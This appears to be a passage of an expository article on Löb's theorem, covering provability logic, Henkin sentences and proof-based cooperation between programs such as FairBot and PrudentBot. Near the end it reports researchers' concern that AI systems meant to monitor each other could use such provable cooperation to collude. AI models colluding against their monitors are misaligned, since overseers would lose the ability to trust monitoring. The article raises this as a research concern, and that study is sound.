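To derive this whole sentence, call it S, and assume □S and □(□C → C). By D3, the second assumption gives □□(□C → C), and combining this with □S by D2 gives □□C. Applying D2 again, to □(□C → C) and □□C, gives □C. This reasoning takes place in T, so ⊢ □S → S, and Löb's theorem gives ⊢ S.

This formalized theorem does not appear in Löb's paper, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* attributes it to him. According to the same entry, the theorem first appeared as a principle of modal logic in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not cover arithmetic.

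Modal logic adds an operator □, usually read as "necessarily", to the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". In provability logic, □ means "T proves". The standard system is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. It has modal versions of D1 and D2, and its characteristic axiom is □(□A → A) → □A. Dick de Jongh showed that D3 follows from these.

In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL is complete for PA, meaning that if PA proves every arithmetical sentence of a given modal form, then GL proves the modal formula. The converse also holds. An algorithm can decide whether GL proves a formula, although none can decide in general whether PA proves a sentence.

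The de Jongh–Sambin fixed-point theorem, from the mid-1970s, applies to any modal formula A(p) in which p occurs only within the scope of □. It states that there is a formula B without p for which GL proves B ↔ A(B), and that any two such formulas B are provably equivalent. Smoryński (2012) recalls in *speaking of provability logic* that Löb worked with de Jongh on the uniqueness of fixed points, which Claudio Bernardi also proved.

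The theorem settles many other questions like Henkin's. For example, suppose a sentence N asserts that T refutes it, so ⊢ N ↔ □¬N. Then N is equivalent to □(0=1), which states without self-reference that T is inconsistent. If T is PA, then T neither proves nor refutes N.

### Kreisel's refutable sentence again

Löb's theorem also clarifies Kreisel's example. The theorem does not apply directly to the formula P2(x), which is x ≠ t2 ∧ Prov(x), because P2 does not meet D2. But it does apply to the sentence that the usual diagonal construction produces from P2.

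That construction gives a term t3 whose value is the Gödel number of P2(t3), that is, of

t3 ≠ t2 ∧ Prov(t3).

The terms t2 and t3 name different sentences, so T proves t3 ≠ t2 by calculating their values. The first half of P2(t3) is therefore provable, and P2(t3) is equivalent in T to Prov(t3), which states that P2(t3) is provable. So P2(t3) is a fixed point of the standard formula Prov, and Löb's theorem implies that T proves it.

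This argument fails for Kreisel's sentence P2(t2) because the first half of the sentence is t2 ≠ t2, which T refutes. T refutes no fixed point of Prov, so P2(t2) is not a fixed point of Prov. Its refutability therefore depends on Kreisel's special construction and does not conflict with Löb's theorem.

### Is the Henkin sentence true?

A sentence provable in T need not be true, even though T is consistent. For example, PA remains consistent when we add the false axiom that PA is inconsistent.

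To conclude that H is true merely because T proves it, we need to assume that T is sound for sentences of this kind. H asserts that some number codes a certain proof, so it is equivalent to a Σ1-sentence, and the usual constructions make H itself a Σ1-sentence. We therefore don't need full soundness, only that T proves no false Σ1-sentences, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Gödel's theorems calls 1-consistency.

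If a sentence H comes directly from the diagonal lemma, there is another way to show that it is true. The equivalence between H and □H then rests on a calculation with Gödel numbers and holds in the natural numbers, even if some other axiom of T is false. Löb's theorem shows that H has a proof, so □H is true, and by the equivalence H is true too.

Other fixed points of Prov can be false if T is unsound. Every theorem of T is a fixed point of Prov, so any false sentence that T proves is a false fixed point.

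Lajevardi and Salehi (2023), in *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences*, construct a less trivial example. They start from a false theorem φ of T and use the diagonal lemma to find a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "φ if and only if ψ is provable". Since T proves φ, it proves ψ ↔ □ψ, and by Löb's theorem it proves ψ. So □ψ is true. Since φ is false, "φ if and only if ψ is provable" is false, and so is ψ.

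T thus proves that ψ is equivalent to its own provability, □ψ. Although ψ is indeed provable, it is false, so the equivalence is also a false theorem. This cannot happen if all the theorems of T are true.

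## LessWrong expositions and cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem is also popular on LessWrong, where contributors use it to reason about programs that prove things about themselves and each other. Their main example, in which two copies of a program must each decide whether to cooperate, is Henkin's question in another form.

### The Cartoon Guide and its puzzle

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem* (2008) presents the proof as a cartoon. Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, introduces PA as a friend whose statements have always turned out to be true, and asks whether PA could prove its own reliability. Gödel's work rules this out in general, so he asks about special cases. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", it would also prove the conjecture.

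The cartoon then goes through the proof in ten steps. Yudkowsky explains the Löb sentence L by comparing it to "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", a version of the paradox at the end of Löb's paper.

The blog post that introduced the cartoon, *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, ended with a puzzle about the deduction theorem. By this theorem, if PA with X as an extra axiom proves Y, then PA alone proves X → Y. Löb's theorem seems to let us prove C whenever we have □C → C, so Yudkowsky "applied" the deduction theorem to get (□C → C) → C for every C. By ordinary logic, this implies ¬□C → C, so every sentence without a proof, including 2=1, would be true.

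Yudkowsky wanted readers to name the exact step that fails in the cartoon proof, and confirmed that it was step 8. Step 7 uses □C → C to derive □L → C, and step 8 applies D1 to conclude □(□L → C). Step 8 is valid if PA proves □C → C. But if □C → C is only an extra axiom, step 7 is a theorem of the extended system, while □ still refers to proofs in PA, so D1 does not apply.

The case of 2=1 confirms this. The conditional □(2=1) → 2=1 is equivalent to Con(PA), and PA + Con(PA) is consistent, so PA + Con(PA) does not prove 2=1. PA does prove the formalized theorem □(□C → C) → □C, which has an additional □ before both the hypothesis and the conclusion.

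Neither the cartoon nor the post mentions Henkin. Both begin with Löb's general theorem, so readers do not learn that the theorem started as an answer to a question about one sentence.

### Attempts at a simpler proof

The mathematician Andrew Critch called the cartoon the best attempt he had seen to make the theorem intuitive, but found it "still quite confusing" because of the sentence L.

One way to simplify the proof is to separate the steps that need the assumption ⊢ □C → C from those that do not. The steps that do not need it prove ⊢ □L ↔ □C for every sentence C, a result sometimes called Löb's Lemma. The rest of the proof then takes only a few lines.

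Critch wanted to remove L altogether. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) conjectured that Löb's theorem has a proof that refers to itself as a whole. Later that year, in *Open technical problem*, Critch asked LessWrong readers for such a proof. He argued that people are used to documents that refer to themselves, such as a contract that mentions "this contract", but rarely meet a sentence that refers only to itself.

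A reply to the post compared Löb's theorem to the Y combinator, which lets programmers write recursive programs in a language where functions cannot refer to themselves by name. Given a function f, the Y combinator produces a fixed point of f, a term that behaves like f applied to that same term. It applies a piece of code to a copy of itself, which avoids writing out f(f(f(...))) forever. The usual proof of Löb's theorem uses a similar kind of self-application, with quoted proofs instead of code.

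A proof cannot contain a direct check of each of its own lines, because it would have to be longer than itself. It has to refer to itself indirectly, and according to the reply, most of the standard proof is already devoted to making that possible. Critch accepted that a new proof would need many of the same techniques, but still expected some readers to find it more intuitive.

### The problem of self-trust

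Yudkowsky suggested that Löb's theorem might cause trouble for AIs that modify themselves. Suppose a program that reasons in a system T will replace itself with a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions are safe, and the successor takes any action that it can prove safe in T. The first program must then infer that an action is safe from the fact that T proves it safe, but by the theorem, T can justify this inference only for statements it already proves.

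*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes other logics for such agents and contrasts them with Critch's approach to cooperation, which uses Löb's theorem.

### FairBot and the Henkin sentence

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

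| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one point more than cooperating. But if both defect, they get 1 each instead of 2.

The game changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate, but adding even a comment to the code of one makes both defect.

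Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. To see what happens when FairBot plays against a copy of itself, let p be the arithmetical sentence that expresses "FairBot cooperates with its copy". Since the two programs are identical, p also expresses that the copy cooperates. By the definition of FairBot,

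⊢ p ↔ □p.

So p is a Henkin sentence, and PA proves it by Löb's theorem. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof of this result.

Before Löb's theorem, it seemed that H could be either true and provable or false and unprovable. Here these possibilities correspond to mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and Barasz and colleagues note that both seem plausible at first.

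Löb's theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as cooperation. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also consider CupodBot, which cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Let r express that CupodBot defects against its copy. Then ⊢ r ↔ □r, so r is also a Henkin sentence. By Löb's theorem r is provable, and both copies defect. In this case and the cooperative one, the programs take the action for which they require a proof.

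### Why the searches do not fail

Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists the FairBot question, and reports that none initially gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Most expected both programs to defect. The argument for defection is that each FairBot needs a proof that the other cooperates, which seems to require a proof that the other has found a proof, and so on without end, so both searches should fail.

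A proof about a program does not have to follow the program step by step. The objection would be a good one if each program had to run the other to predict its action, since the two simulations would never finish. As Critch, Dennis and Russell explain, the proof of Löb's theorem avoids this regress by starting from the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then the programs cooperate". The only fact it uses about the programs' strategies is that a proof of cooperation would make them cooperate. The programs only have to search through all possible proofs until they reach this one.

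### Different programs and exploitation

Two FairBots can cooperate even if their code is different. Let p express that the first cooperates with the second, and q that the second cooperates with the first. Then

⊢ p ↔ □q and ⊢ q ↔ □p.

Neither equivalence alone has the form of Henkin's. But a proof of p∧q would yield proofs of both p and q, so ⊢ □(p∧q) → (□p ∧ □q). The two equivalences then give ⊢ □(p∧q) → p∧q, and Löb's theorem gives ⊢ p∧q.

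An opponent exploits FairBot if it defects while FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, so no program can exploit it if PA is sound. A program that defects against FairBot then gets 1, and one that cooperates gets at most 2. Two FairBots get 2 each, so neither could do better as a different program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses Löb's theorem to show that FairBot cooperates with its copy, as part of an argument that the pair is in equilibrium.

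FairBot can be exploited if its proof system is consistent but not sound. Suppose it searches for proofs in PA + ¬Con(PA), which is such a system, and its opponent cooperates if and only if the opponent finds a PA proof of 0=1. The opponent never finds one, so it defects. But PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that such a proof exists and hence that the opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates and gets 0.

Another weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA + Con(PA) proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

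The stronger system is necessary because of the second incompleteness theorem. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA does not prove the false sentence that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot verify that FairBot defects, because it would have to prove that PA does not prove this sentence, and hence that PA is consistent. With the extra axiom Con(PA), the verification succeeds, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

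### Searches with a limit

The original FairBot may have to search forever before it can defect, so Barasz and colleagues treat their agents as formulas of arithmetic rather than practical programs. Critch's FairBot_k searches only for proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. Let □_k φ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters, and let p(k) mean that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy. Then ⊢ p(k) ↔ □_k p(k), but the ordinary Löb's theorem does not guarantee that p(k) has a proof of at most k characters.

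Critch proved a bounded version. Suppose that T proves, for all k at once,

□_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k),

where f is a computable function that grows fast enough. Then there is a threshold beyond which T proves p(k) for all k. For FairBot_k, f(k) is simply k, so the copies cooperate if k is large enough.

How fast f must grow depends on how long T's proofs about proofs are. Suppose T can prove that a given proof of k characters exists using at most E(k) characters. Then f(k) must grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. The logarithm appears because a proof about a particular k must include k written out, which takes about log k digits. Critch expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in practical systems, in which case f(k) = k easily meets the condition.

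The proof gives the Löb sentence its own length limit, g(k), so the sentence reads "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". The limit must be large enough for the sentence's own proof, which takes roughly log k characters, but small enough that T can verify a proof of length g(k) within f(k) characters.

Critch extended the result to any two programs that each cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will cooperate, provided each also allows longer proofs when its opponent is a longer program. A later version of the work, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, where Henkin had asked his question.

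Nobody has worked out how large k must be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem and asks for an explicit threshold in a specific proof system. Solving it also requires showing that the system itself can verify the growth rates used in Critch's proof.

Duclaux and colleagues checked the bounded theory in the proof assistant Lean, including the cooperation of FairBot_k with itself. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. The work also settled what happens when FairBot_k plays CupodBot with the same limit k, a problem that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and any proof into an equally long one, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. Since no opponent can exploit FairBot_k, it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

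Some pairings remain undecided because one program would have to prove, within its own limit, that another program's search fails. Whether it can do so depends on an open question about how many characters a system needs to prove that it has no contradiction of length up to n. PrudentBot avoids a similar difficulty by using a stronger system, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that a stronger system does not help when proof length is limited.

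Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight kinds of program in which the more successful kinds became more common. Every population reached full cooperation, but this result depends partly on the choice of programs. With one larger set of ten kinds, 97.5% of populations reached it. They do not consider such cooperation necessarily good, because AI systems meant to monitor each other could use it to collude.

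### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a way to get cooperation without Löb's theorem. Payor's lemma states that if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) gives the proof in six lines:

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), by logic.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, **by assumption**.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1.
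6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

Löb's theorem would give x directly from line 4, but the proof uses the assumption a second time instead. The proof needs neither D3 nor a self-referential sentence like L.

To apply the lemma, let x express that everyone in a group cooperates, and suppose that each member cooperates if and only if it finds a proof of □x → x. Critch reads □x → x to mean that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if it can verify that it will cooperate, then it will. Because the members are defined this way, ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, so the lemma gives ⊢ x and everyone cooperates. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch counts about six lines of logic for a proof of this kind, compared with about 18 if one first proves Löb's theorem.

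Payor's lemma cannot replace Löb's theorem as an answer to Henkin's question. To apply it to H, we would need T to prove □(□H → H) → H. Since T proves □H → H, by D1 it also proves □(□H → H). So T proves the required premise only if it proves H, which is what we are trying to show.

Payor's lemma is not enough to prove that every Henkin sentence is provable. Feferman provability satisfies D1 and D2, so the lemma holds for it, but some of its Henkin sentences are independent.

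For standard provability, □x and □(□x → x) are equivalent. Line 2 gives □x → □(□x → x), and the formalized Löb's theorem gives the converse. So the members of the group cooperate exactly when T proves that everyone will. Abram Demski (2025) notes in *Comparing Payor & Löb* that this equivalence depends on Löb's theorem. The equivalence also explains why an outsider who always defects cannot exploit the members if T is sound. Löb's theorem therefore helps to show that the members are safe, even though it isn't needed to prove that they cooperate with each other.

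Payor had hoped to find something more general than Löb's theorem. But in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, he observed that the main mechanism of several related constructions "really does echo Löb's theorem". He used this mechanism to prove the theorem. The proof still relies on self-reference, though in a different form, through a sentence X for which ⊢ X ↔ □(X → A).

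### Cooperation between people

Critch believes that reasoning of this kind "sometimes already does work, in real world agents". People who expect that being confident in a joint project would make it succeed may become confident for that reason, without having to imagine what each of the others thinks about everyone else.

Löb's theorem does not strictly apply to such cases, because human beliefs are not the theorems of a formal system that satisfies D1 to D3. Someone can believe that a bank would survive if its customers trusted it but still expect it to fail. Critch's reading of Payor's lemma also requires a group to verify that it is trustworthy, and he acknowledges that a group of people can fail to understand itself.

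Uncertainty creates a further difficulty. Demski points out that we can think our belief about x is very probably accurate without thinking x is probable, for example when we are confident that x is false. Demski also considers Löb-based cooperation fragile, because it can depend on whether the participants reason in PA or in PA + Con(PA), even if they are confident that both are sound. This fragility applies particularly to general decision procedures. Barasz and colleagues showed that simple FairBots can cooperate despite using different systems.
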